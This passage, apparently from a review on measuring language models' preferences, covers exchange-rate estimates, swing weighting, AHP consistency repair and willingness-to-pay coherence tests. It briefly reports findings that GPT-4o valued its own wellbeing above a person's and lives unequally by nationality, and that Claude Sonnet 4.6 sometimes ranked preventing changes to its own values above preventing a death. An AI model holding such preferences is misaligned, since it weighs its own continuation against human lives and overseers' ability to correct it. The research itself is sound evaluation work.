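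The estimated gap in value between two outcomes depends on the formula the analyst uses to convert choice frequencies into values. Suppose a language model picks A over B 75% of the time and C over D 99.9% of the time. A formula based on the normal curve gives a gap between C and D that is 4.6 times as large as the gap between A and B. Many analysts would instead use a logit model, in which the chance of choosing an option rises with its advantage along a slightly different S-shaped curve. For the same answers, the logit model gives a ratio of 6.3.

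The estimated gap between two outcomes also depends on σ. Mazeika and colleagues estimated a separate σ for each outcome, while *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) sets σ to 1 for all 500 of its items. If a model chooses x over y in 84% of answers, the gap is 1.41 when both standard deviations are 1 and 2.83 when both are 2.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, raise the same problem about the human feedback that companies use to train models. They imagine one pair of responses that differ only in an obvious spelling mistake, and another in which one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. People would almost always choose the better response in both pairs, so a model based on choice frequencies would treat the two improvements as equally important. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that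 uses only which response won can always find the model the developer would most prefer, however many comparisons it uses.

One proposal is to ask people for their willingness to pay, the most they would give for something. Five people put a sum on the improvement from the worse response to the better one in more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these sums predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on which response won. The comparison favours the first model because it was trained and tested on the same kind of data, and the sums were hypothetical, since nobody had to pay them. Still, the difference should have been small if wins alone had carried the same information about the strength of preferences.

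### From utilities to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues did use graded amounts for their exchange rates. Each outcome in this part of the study was a quantity N of some good X, such as lives in a particular country. They fitted a utility to every quantity separately, as before, and then drew a curve through the results for each good:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The intercept b_X is the utility of a single unit, since ln(1) is 0, and the slope a_X is how fast utility rises as the quantity grows. A quantity N_X of one good is as good as a quantity N_Y of another when the two curves are equally high, which gives

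ln(N_Y) = (a_X ln(N_X) + b_X − b_Y) / a_Y

In an invented example, both curves have a slope of 0.5, and saving one life has a utility of 0 in country X and −1.15 in country Y. One life in X is then worth e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, lives in Y. With a slope of 1, the same gap in utility would give a rate of 3.2, and with a slope of 0.25 it would give a rate of about 100. The rate depends on how strongly the model responds to the number of lives saved, as well as on how much it favours one country. A model that barely distinguishes between saving 10 people and saving 100 has a flat curve, so even a modest preference for one country produces an enormous rate. In the example, if all the standard deviations are 1, the model picks one life in X over one life in Y in only 79% of answers.

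If the slopes differ, the exchange rate depends on the quantities compared. Suppose country Y's curve has a slope of 0.4 and an intercept of −0.92. One life in X is still worth about 10 in Y, but 100 lives in X are worth about 3,150 in Y, or about 32 lives in Y for each life in X. Starting from one life in Y instead gives a rate of 6.3. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into one rate per pair of goods, so the published figures don't show any such variation.

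The exchange rates can still be right even though the logarithm makes the step from 1 life to 10 as valuable as the step from 100 to 1,000. A model that valued every life equally but misjudged totals by a fixed percentage would produce the same kind of curve, and the quantities at which two goods had equal value would still be correct.

Their main results were for GPT-4o. Besides the rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life, they found that it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. They also compared how much it valued the wellbeing of different individuals, measured in quality-adjusted life years (a year in full health counts as one). GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AI systems above that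 of certain people. The logarithmic curves fitted closely, and the researchers dropped any good whose curve had a mean squared error above 0.05.

Small errors in utility still make a large difference to the exchange rate. Fitted utilities in the study run from about −3 to 3. In the invented example with equal slopes, raising or lowering one curve by 0.2, a thirtieth of that range, changes the exchange rate by a factor of 1.5. A shift of that size would barely change a ranking of 500 outcomes.

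### Indifference and the missing neutral answer

A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot report that it values two groups equally. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how adding a neutral option changes the results. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in every pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate study, in both orders and three times over. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose the middle for 100% of the pairs, so every country got the same score. On a four-point scale without a middle, it ranked some countries above others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. Khan and colleagues conclude that the unequal values may come from the design of the questions rather than a stable bias in the model.

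*Utility Engineering* addresses the general worry about indifference. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked option A whichever way round the two appeared. In both orders, it picked the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always picking A as GPT-4o's way of expressing indifference when it has to choose. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to pick B.) Averaging over the two orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, and they found that the fitted utilities then predicted held-out choices much better for a wide range of models. On this account, if GPT-4o had been indifferent between nationalities, their scores would have been equal, but they weren't. Mazeika and colleagues also anticipate a result like Khan and colleagues', remarking that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country if asked outright.

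Both results can be right. Training may have taught GPT-4o to answer "No preference" to any direct question about the worth of nationalities, whatever its forced choices would show. But a lean that appears only when the neutral answer is unavailable may be only a tie-breaker, too weak to outweigh a single extra life. Choice frequencies between equal numbers of people can't distinguish a tie-breaker from a stronger lean, because a model that applies a tie-breaker every time will favour one country in 100% of its answers. Varying the numbers makes it possible to tell them apart. If GPT-4o had only been breaking ties, it would have switched to the American group as soon as that group was larger, and the exchange rate would have been close to 1. The rate of ten is therefore some evidence of a stronger lean. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, as they point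 out, so their experiment doesn't show how strong the lean is.

Averaging over orders also distorts the size of small gaps. For example, a model might prefer x by 0.5 and have a bias of 2 towards whichever option comes first, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in each comparison. It would pick x 99% of the time when x comes first and 7% when x comes second, for an average of 53%. Without the position bias, it would pick x 69% of the time. Fitting the 53% average gives a gap of 0.08 instead of 0.5, so the analyst records a real preference as near-indifference.

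### What the question seems to ask

Mazeika and colleagues describe GPT-4o as "willing to trade off" lives in one country for lives in another, but the prompt doesn't include a trade. It presents two observations, and the model chooses which implied state of the world is better. An option in which doctors save 100 people in one country doesn't specify what happens to the people in the other option, so a model could reasonably treat the question as a choice between two pieces of news.

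News of an outcome is also evidence about what caused it. If we heard that a hospital in Iceland had saved 50 people from snakebites, we would be glad but also alarmed, since Iceland has no wild snakes. The same news from India would simply be good. Someone could prefer the Indian news without valuing Indian lives above Icelandic ones. It is hard to say how much this affects the published rates, but a prompt that stated who dies under each option would remove much of the doubt.

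Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompt mattered. They translated the questions from English into six other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options, and tried other phrasings, such as "Which of these choices would you select?" They also put the questions after long passages of unrelated software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini, correlated strongly across all these variations. This is good evidence that the rankings don't depend on superficial features of the prompt. However, none of these variations specified what happens to the people in the option the model rejects. Exchange rates could also shift despite a high correlation, because the correlation covers outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact.

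### The same choices in different jobs

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, measured how much the rates change when the model is doing a different task. They gave five models, ranging from the small Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same choices in five contexts. One was the question on its own. In the others, the model had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The model could reason for up to 768 tokens (words or parts of words) before choosing.

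The choices covered 50 outcomes in six domains: human life, money, animals, world events, the power of AI systems, and the model's own fate. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs ten times in each order within each context, for a total of 122,500 answers per model.

The overall order of outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 (1 means identical rankings). But 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. When Trhlik and colleagues compared an outcome's rank in two contexts, they found a significant difference 34% of the time for animals, 24% for human life, and 7% for world events such as nuclear war. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to its own values or design above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing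 a video script and for none in the other contexts.

Exchange rates between outcomes changed more across contexts than the outcomes' ranks did. Trhlik and colleagues calculated each rate by dividing the utility of one outcome by that of another. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context, which makes the ratios meaningful because each compares two departures from the status quo. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. By model, this median ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. For comparisons of human lives with $1 million or $100 million, it was 1.89.

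Some of this spread is due to chance, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. Trhlik and colleagues ran their controls for chance and wording in a companion experiment, in which models compared 15 countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for a paraphrase and 5% for a change in the setting that controls randomness. So context has an effect of its own, but we can't tell from this experiment how much of the 2.47 is due to it. For one pair in ten, the largest ratio was more than 22 times the smallest, averaged across the models. Some of the most extreme cases probably occur because the ratios become unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero.

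These ratios are also not amounts of money. Trhlik and colleagues write that the monetary equivalent of a life can nearly double from one context to another, which would follow if utility rose in proportion to money. If utility rises with the logarithm of money, as in Mazeika and colleagues' curves, a 1.89-fold change in the ratio could correspond to a far larger change in the sum.

The study used only English prompts, and it doesn't distinguish a change in what the model values from a change in what the model thinks the user wants. For example, a model drafting a video script in someone else's voice may choose what that person would choose. An agency that wants to know how a model will handle its records doesn't need this distinction, because it cares about the choices the model makes in that job. But it should ask about exposure and waiting in the context of the records system, because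 a rate measured without that context may be off by a factor of two or more.

### Whether preferred outcomes work as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman asked whether their fitted utilities would predict anything besides further choices between A and B. They reasoned that a model might work harder to bring about outcomes it really values more.

The seven models did four kinds of writing task: essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each task came in two versions that differed only in this outcome, which came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third of the same domain in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces of writing without seeing the promised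 outcomes, and the majority decided the winner. The experiment covered 8,400 pairs of prompts.

A result of 50% would mean that the promise made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman also tested other changes to the prompt, to make sure that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Difference between the two prompts | Wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
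| Highly ranked outcome, or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for a strong effort, or no plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The highly ranked outcome made no significant difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of them. The result for harmful outcomes matters most for interpreting the others because it shows that the models took the promised consequence into account, at least when training had probably taught them to oppose it.

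The experiment rules out a large effect of preferred outcomes on the quality of writing, but it can't rule out a win rate of 53%. There is also reason to expect a small effect even if the fitted preferences are real. The two outcomes in each comparison came from the same domain, and in three of the four domains the low-ranked outcome still saved lives. The models may have ranked these outcomes consistently but had only weak preferences between them. The 94.4% accuracy can't exclude this, because it measures how well the fit predicts the choices, not how strong the preferences are.

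Mazeika and colleagues had reported a closer link between utilities and behaviour. They asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at a Boston museum, and compared the replies with utilities from forced choices. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. This shows that preferences carry over from one kind of question to another, but both kinds are hypothetical and take no effort to answer. Slama and colleagues (2026), whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences predicted the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

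## Weights and importance ratios that models state

An evaluator can also ask a model for its weights directly, without having it make choices. Nobody seems to have published a study that gives a language model a swing-weight questionnaire about its own priorities. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026), four models chose which of two of their own attributes a future update should improve. Some prompts added that improving one attribute would reduce the other. But the prompts didn't specify how much the attributes would change, and the models gave no scores, so the study produced a ranking of 32 attributes without trade-off weights.

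Researchers more often ask models for importance ratios to use in other people's decisions, such as where to build a solar power plant. The resulting weights describe how much each criterion should count in the task, according to the model, but they don't show how the model would trade off values in its own choices.

### How to put the questionnaire to a model

For the records system, the questionnaire could be a single prompt:

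> A public-records system exposes 10,000 personal records, wrongly delays a benefit for 500 people and costs £2 million. You can improve one of these to its best level: no records exposed, nobody delayed, or no cost. Which improvement matters most to you? Give it 100 points. Then score each of the other two from 0 to 100 by how much it matters in comparison.

An evaluator could use it as follows.

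1. State both ends of every range, and describe every swing as an improvement.
2. Ask for the most valued swing first, and only then for the scores.
3. Start each run in a fresh context, so that the model can't see its earlier answers and repeat them.
4. Shuffle the order of the attributes. Three attributes have six possible orders, so ten runs of each make 60.
5. Convert each run's scores into weights before averaging, because the 100 points may go to different swings in different runs.
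6. Change one range and do it all again.

Suppose the runs give exposure 100, waiting 60 and cost 20, like the official's scores. The evaluator then lowers the worst level of exposure to 5,000 records and runs the model in another 60 fresh contexts. With straight-line value functions, a model whose values hadn't changed would give waiting 100, exposure 83 and cost 33, and one wrongful wait would still be worth 12 records. If the model instead keeps exposure at 100 and raises waiting to 75 and cost to 25, a wait is worth 7.5 records. The range sensitivity index is then 0.4, between Fischer's figures for people using direct ratings (0.12) and swing weights (0.62).

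Random variation shouldn't hide a shift of this size. If the score for waiting has a standard deviation of 15 points across runs, its average over 60 runs has a standard error of about 2 points.

The shape of the value function could mislead the evaluator, though. If half the value of cutting exposure lies in the last 1,000 records, halving the range removes much less than half of the value. With waiting still at 60, the weight on exposure should then fall from 100 to 72 rather than 50. The model in the example in effect lowered it to 80, which is fairly close to 72. The evaluator should ask which level is halfway in value on each attribute before counting a small adjustment as a failure.

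*Prioritising data items for business analytics* (2020), which used swing weighting to decide what personnel data a company should collect, recommends talking with participants about the reasons for their judgments. An evaluator can ask a model for its reasons too, but replying to them might influence the next score it gives, so it is safer to record the reasons without replying.

The other difficulty is that ordinary swing weighting asks about unnatural options, in which every attribute but one is at its worst. *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of how to manage an invasive species, departs from the method for this reason. A model might object to a system that leaks every record and pays nobody on time, or treat the question as a trick. Narrower, more realistic ranges would help, and the exchange rate can be calculated from them just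 as well.

### Importance ratios for other people's decisions

In the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare criteria in pairs and rate their relative importance as a ratio from 1 to 9. Ten criteria require 45 comparisons, and expert time is expensive, so several groups have used language models in place of experts.

*LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (Kampourakis, Kavallieratos et al., 2025) used ChatGPT 5 to weight ten criteria for cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where security staff practise against attacks. The model was prompted to simulate a panel of four specialists, including a security engineer and a training coordinator. The resulting weights were 0.317 for realism, 0.254 for security and isolation, and 0.016 for cost. The consistency ratio (CR) was 0.069, within the usual limit of 0.1.

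That CR is weak evidence of coherent judgment, because the prompt also told ChatGPT to check that its CR was below 0.10. The 1-to-9 scale caused some of the remaining inconsistency. ChatGPT judged realism to be twice as important as security, and security nine times as important as cost, which implies that realism is 18 times as important as cost. The scale stops at 9, so ChatGPT answered 9. In the final weights, realism is about 20 times as important as cost.

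Kampourakis and colleagues included in the prompt a table describing poor, middling and good levels of each criterion, but they asked which criterion is more important rather than which improvement is worth more. The weight of 0.016 on cost could therefore reflect a judgment that cost differs little between platforms, or a general view that money should come last. They had no human panel to compare with, and they call the weights illustrative until someone checks them with real experts.

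GPT-5.2 did less well when it had no such instruction to check its own consistency. In *CritLens*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had it write criteria for 20 decisions in areas such as travel, health and finance, and then compare the criteria in pairs. Of the 117 resulting sets of comparisons, 67 (57.3%) had a CR of 0.1 or less. The average CR was 0.105 and the worst was 0.404.

People find this hard too. For a legal test set in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026) trained pairs of law students to choose criteria and compare them. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 resulting sets because the criteria were invalid or the comparisons were inconsistent.

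Agreement with human experts depends a good deal on the model and the prompt. Memduhoğlu, Fulman and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models as virtual experts*, compared six models with ten regional experts on 14 criteria for siting solar plants. The best combination of model and prompt reached a correlation of 0.838 with the experts' consensus, close to the usual agreement between experts. Prompts that described a panel of experts worked better than prompts that gave little context or prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Models gave too little weight to the terrain and too much to roads and grid connections, and some models' answers varied much more than others' when they were asked again. Wu and colleagues cite a higher figure, 0.99, for a model that other researchers had trained further on agricultural management documents.

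A model's weights can correlate highly with experts' weights and still imply different trade-offs. Suppose experts give three criteria weights of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and a model gives 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. The correlation is 1, because each of the model's weights is 40% as far from the average as the experts' weight, in the same direction. Yet the experts weight the first criterion 2.5 times as heavily as the third, while the model weights it only about 1.4 times as heavily.

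Han and colleagues had four small models choose criteria, weigh them and pick an answer on questions such as whether a judge's conduct was ethical, then compared the final answers with the students' decisions. With a single set of instructions, GPT-4o mini agreed with the students 80% of the time and Llama 3 8B 48% of the time. Since many different weights can lead to the same answer, even 80% agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4o mini weighed the criteria as the students did.

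### What automatic repair hides

After finding that 50 of GPT-5.2's 117 sets failed the consistency test, Wu and colleagues ran a repair program on all of them. Every set then passed, and the average CR fell from 0.105 to 0.007. The program searches for ratios on the 1-to-9 scale that pass the test and stay close to a target, starting with the ratios that affect the CR most. The 100% pass rate shows that the search works, but it adds no information about GPT-5.2's judgment. The model's original answers contradicted one another more than the usual limit allows in 43% of the sets.

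For example, the three ratios from the official's colleague, which had a CR of about 0.19, give two different values for a wrongful wait. Over the original ranges, her direct comparison of exposure with waiting makes it worth 10 records, while her other two answers together make it worth 40.

One simple repair calculates the ratios between the weights derived from her answers (0.452, 0.359 and 0.190) and rounds each ratio to the nearest value on the scale. The ratios of 1.26, 1.89 and 2.38 become 1, 2 and 2. These are exactly consistent with each other, so the CR is now 0, and a wait is worth 20 records. Anyone who saw only the repaired table would conclude that she was perfectly consistent and that her rate was 20, although none of her answers implied that rate.

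Analysts check consistency partly to learn when to ask again. According to *Improving AHP consistency through cognitive collaboration with large language models* (2025), people's inconsistency often comes from not understanding the task well enough rather than from a mathematical slip. *CritLens* has a second tool that is better suited to deciding what to ask again, a display of which comparisons conflict. An expert weighting criteria for a business hotel used it to find that most of the conflict among the cost criteria came from cancellation flexibility. He changed one comparison involving that criterion in three steps, watching the effect, and the CR fell from 0.183 to 0.080. An evaluator needs a model's original answers to tell whether a conflict comes from an ambiguous criterion, random variation between answers, or the lack of any stable ratio to report.

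Other systems discard the evidence in other ways. In *Doc2AHP* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), several AI agents compare the criteria separately, and the system averages their ratios. The averages still "frequently" fail the consistency test, so the system then fits the closest consistent set of weights that follows a leader agent's instructions, such as that safety should count for significantly more than cost. The final weights don't show whether any single agent was consistent, and the paper warns that purely numerical repair can distort what the experts meant. *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026) goes further and calculates the ratios from statistical distances in the data, which guarantees consistency but leaves no judgment to test.

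The problem becomes more serious when a system treats the CR after repair as a sign of quality. In *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process*, He, Smirnov and colleagues (2026) had models weight the criteria for judging which of two answers is better. Their program adjusts ratios that conflict badly with the others. If the CR is still above 0.15, the model must produce a new set of ratios. The final verdict blends a score based on these weights with a score that the model gives directly. The weighted score's share is e^(−7 × CR), which is 100% at a CR of 0 and 35% at 0.15. If a model's ratios conflicted badly but were easy to repair, its weighted score therefore counts as much as that of a model that was consistent from the start.

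The repaired weights can still be useful. The blend used by He and colleagues raised the accuracy of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b from 69.8% to 77.6%, though it did not improve the strongest model they tested. Yang and colleagues' system for weighting marking criteria sends inconsistent comparisons back to the model, along with its earlier verdicts and reasons, and keeps the new set only if the CR is lower. This improved accuracy on five of six benchmarks, by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points, and made no difference on the sixth.

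That justifies repairing the answers if the goal is a good marking scheme. But a study of whether a model has stable trade-offs should report the consistency ratio (CR) of the model's first answers, before any repair or second attempt.

### Rating amounts alone or side by side

In swing weighting, unlike in most rating tasks, the respondent sees all the swings together. This difference matters a great deal for language models.

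Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). They treat the answers as reports of how a model values outcomes, not as evidence that it feels anything. The models rated the 40 outcomes under three conditions: each in a separate prompt, one at a time with earlier ratings in view, and all in one list.

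They described the ratings with a curve, fitted separately to gains and losses:

rating = β × x^ρ

Here x is the sum of money, β sets the overall strength of the ratings, and ρ sets how the ratings scale with the sum. When ρ is 1, doubling the sum doubles the rating. When ρ is close to 0, the sum hardly affects the rating. When nine models rated each sum alone, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, far below the usual estimate of 0.88 from people's choices. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 completed all three conditions and repeated them with rises and falls in a share price.

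| What the model could see | ρ for gambles | ρ for share prices | Rating of £10 relative to £1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 | 1.4–1.6 times |
| One outcome and its earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 | 2.2–3.6 times |
| All the outcomes | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 | 7.4–9.5 times |

The last column follows from the exponents for gambles. Comparison probably explains at least part of the effect, because the ratings also moved closer to a straight line in the middle condition, where the model still answered one question at a time. The list changed both the information available to the model and the format of the answer, and a list might by itself encourage evenly spaced ratings.

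When the models rated sums alone, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than equal losses, the reverse of the loss aversion that people usually show in their choices. Gemini 3 Flash put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only about halfway to the bottom. Much of this asymmetry also depended on the format. When rating all the gambling outcomes in one list, GPT-5 nano treated gains and losses alike, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly.

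These results favour swing weighting over scoring each attribute in its own prompt. If a model scored the exposure swing with a ρ of 0.2, halving the range would lower the score only from 100 to 87. With a straight-line value function, the score should fall to 50. With a ρ of 0.98, the score would fall to 51.

They also show why step 1 of the questionnaire describes every swing as an improvement. If the evaluator described one swing as a gain ("records protected") and the other as a loss ("people made to wait"), a model that rated gains twice as strongly as losses would count a wrongful wait as equal to 6 records instead of 12. When every swing is described as a gain, a factor that applies equally to all of them cancels out.

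The near-linear ratings may not carry over to a real swing questionnaire. Marks and Vollberg's list showed 20 different gains in the same unit, so a model could use the fact that £10 is ten times £1. A swing questionnaire shows only one amount of each attribute. When the evaluator halves the range of exposure in a fresh context, the prompt contains no sign that another run offered twice as much. Showing a model everything at once can also make its judgments worse. When Yang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare all the pairs of marking criteria in one query instead of separately, accuracy fell on every benchmark, from 78.3% to 75.8% on one.

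An evaluator could test whether seeing both ranges together changes the model's weights by adding a second version of the questionnaire. This version would list two exposure swings, from 10,000 records to none and from 5,000 to none, next to waiting and cost. Weights proportional to the two swings wouldn't settle what the model values, because it might only be calculating that 5,000 is half of 10,000. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models in their own study similarly switch from associations learned in training to calculating from the numbers in view. The evaluator would therefore compare the two versions. Suppose a wrongful wait is worth 12 records at both ranges when the swings appear together, but 12 at the larger range and 7.5 at the smaller when each appears in a fresh context. The model then adjusts fully for the range only when both amounts are in view. An agent that handles records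 requests one at a time would usually see only one amount.

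## Amounts at which a model is indifferent

An evaluator can calculate an exchange rate from swing scores or importance ratios, or ask the model for the rate in one of two ways. The first is a matching question, such as how many extra exposed records would offset sparing 100 people a wrongful wait. The second is to make many yes-or-no offers that would all spare the same 100 people but expose different numbers of extra records. The model's indifference point is the number of extra records at which it accepts half the time.

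To find that number, the evaluator fits a logit model to the yes-or-no answers:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁x))

Here x is the number of extra records, β₀ sets how often the model accepts when x is zero, and β₁ sets how fast acceptance changes as x grows. The model accepts 50% of the time when x = −β₀/β₁. If β₀ is 6 and β₁ is −0.005, the model accepts 88% of the time at 800 records, 50% at 1,200 and 12% at 1,600. So 1,200 records offset 100 waits, which is 12 records per person.

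Asking a model directly for its rate takes fewer calls, but the model can reply with a number even if it has no stable rate. Offers take dozens of calls, but they can show that there is no rate, because acceptance may never cross 50%. However, a model that tends to turn down deals of any kind will appear to give privacy more weight than it does.

An acceptance rate near 50% at a single amount doesn't prove indifference, though. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small open model, Qwen3-4B, chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of one to five years, which only the first payment could meet, but Qwen still picked the later payment 47% to 53% of the time. Its choices depended mostly on the order of the options, and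 raising the later sum from $100,000 to $500,000 made almost no difference. A model near its indifference point would have picked the later payment more often when the sum was larger.

### Two questions that should agree

Developers are building assistants that ask a language model how much a user would pay for various things, fit a utility function to the answers, and use that function to choose for the user. This works only if a single function can reproduce the answers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one can, and is the most direct test so far of whether the amounts models give are coherent.

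They asked two kinds of question. In an item query, they described a flight, apartment or hotel room without a price and asked for the most the user would pay for it. In an offer-pair query, they described two items with their prices and asked how much to add to the second price to make the user indifferent between the offers. A negative answer means the second offer would have to become cheaper.

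One assumption links the two:

U(x, p) = U(x) − p

U(x) is what item x is worth to the user in dollars, and p is its price. Economists call this form quasi-linear. Each item has its own value, with no rule for how attributes such as travel time and airline combine. Interactions between attributes therefore can't cause a failure, though they could with the additive value function.

Suppose flight A costs $200 and flight B costs $300, and a model's answers to item queries are that the user would pay up to $350 for A and $480 for B. The user would gain $150 from buying A and $180 from buying B, so B is better by $30, and the answer to the offer-pair query should be +$30. If the model's answer is −$20 instead, the results of the two methods differ by $50, or 20% of the average price. Ford and colleagues call this cross-method test P2. The preference also reverses here, as it does when people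 choose one gamble but put a higher price on the other. An assistant that relied on item queries would book B, and one that relied on the offer-pair query would book A.

Their path test, P1, is a chain check that uses only offer-pair queries. Flight C has the same airline as A and the same travel time as B. If the model answers +$40 for the step from A to C and −$30 for the step from C to B, the steps add up to +$10. The model's direct answer for A to B was −$20, so the gap is $30.

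To measure the overall disagreement, Ford and colleagues find the item values that best fit all the answers. In the example, the item queries imply that B is worth $130 more than A, while the direct offer-pair answer implies $80 more (the $100 price difference minus $20). The best-fitting values are $366.67 for A and $463.33 for B, which miss each of the three answers by $16.67. The root mean squared error, the measure Ford and colleagues report, is therefore also $16.67, or 6.7% of the average price. This error is a third of the $50 contradiction because the fit spreads the contradiction over three answers.

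### How far the answers disagree

The study ran each of its 60 item queries and 240 offer-pair queries 15 times on six models, each time in a fresh context. Every query included one of nine short descriptions of a user, three for each kind of purchase. One, for example, describes a traveller who mainly wants a short trip and would pay somewhat more for it.

In the table, the fit error is a percentage of the average price. A model fails a comparison if the 95% interval for the gap between the two estimates excludes zero. A reversal means that the two methods rank different offers higher, by more than chance would explain.

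| Model | Fit error: flights | Fit error: apartments | Fit error: hotels | Failed path test (of 96) | Failed cross-method test (of 48) | Cross-method reversals (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
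| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

For five of the models, no single utility function of this form fitted the answers for any of the nine users. For Qwen, the test ruled out such a function for four of the users.

A gap counts as a failure only if it is large compared with the variation between repeated answers, so a model with erratic answers fails less often. Qwen's low failure rates therefore don't show that it is the most coherent model, and its fit errors for flights and hotels were the largest of the six models. Claude Opus 4.8 had much smaller fit errors but failed the path test most often, probably because its answers were steadier.

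The size of the gaps is a better guide. Even after allowing for random variation, the gap between methods was at least a quarter of the average price in 2 to 10 of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. Of the 46 such gaps across all six models, 37 concerned hotels.

The hotel results may look worse partly because of the design. The hotel queries involved only three rooms, with ratings of 0.5, 2.8 and 5 stars, so the fit had three values to adjust for every 23 answers. For flights it had 19 values for 38 answers, so it could accommodate contradictory answers more easily. Ford and colleagues warn against treating the differences between domains as a controlled comparison.

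The hotel queries also depend more on the quasi-linear assumption, because each room appeared at $100, $550 and $1,000, while each apartment appeared at only one rent. A traveller with $500 in total might pay at most $450 for a plain room and, because she has no more, $500 for a luxurious one. But if both rooms cost $100, she might pay another $200 for the luxurious one. The cross-method test would record a gap of $150 between that $200 and the $50 difference in her maximum prices, even though a utility function that took her budget into account could reproduce both answers. Some of the hotel error may therefore come from the wrong assumption about money rather than from incoherence. Budgets are a less convincing explanation for the errors on flights, which cost a few hundred dollars, and GPT-5.5 failed the cross-method test in all 18 flight comparisons.

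Breaking a comparison into smaller steps increased the errors. In a separate check, Ford and colleagues took four changes in a single feature, such as travel time, and divided each into as many as 16 steps. GPT-OSS 120B's path sum differed from its direct answer by 8.3% of the average price with two steps and by 36.2% with 16. The other five models also had larger errors at 16 steps than at two. A small bias in each answer could explain this, since $2 per step adds up to $32 over 16 steps. Four paths are too few to show how the error grows in general.

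The models gave all of these answers on behalf of a user whom the prompt described in a sentence or two, and such a description fits people with very different incomes. A model might assume a richer traveller when it answers an item query than when it compares two offers. Its answers would then conflict even if it valued flights consistently for each traveller. This possibility makes the study weaker evidence about a model's own priorities, though conflicting answers are a problem for the developer of a booking assistant whatever their cause.

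Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so the results don't show whether the models are less coherent than the users they stand in for. The results also don't show which of two conflicting answers is closer to what a user wants, or whether yes-or-no offers would have produced the same amounts.

### Prices for waiting, walking, hunger and pain

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) used yes-or-no offers to measure how much money it takes for a model to accept discomfort on a user's behalf. The six models, all since superseded, played an assistant that makes every decision for the user. In the waiting scenario, the user has arrived for an appointment and can get part of the price back by waiting. In the others, the user can walk to a different address, wait longer for a food delivery with nothing else to eat at home, or take an electric shock in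 an experiment.

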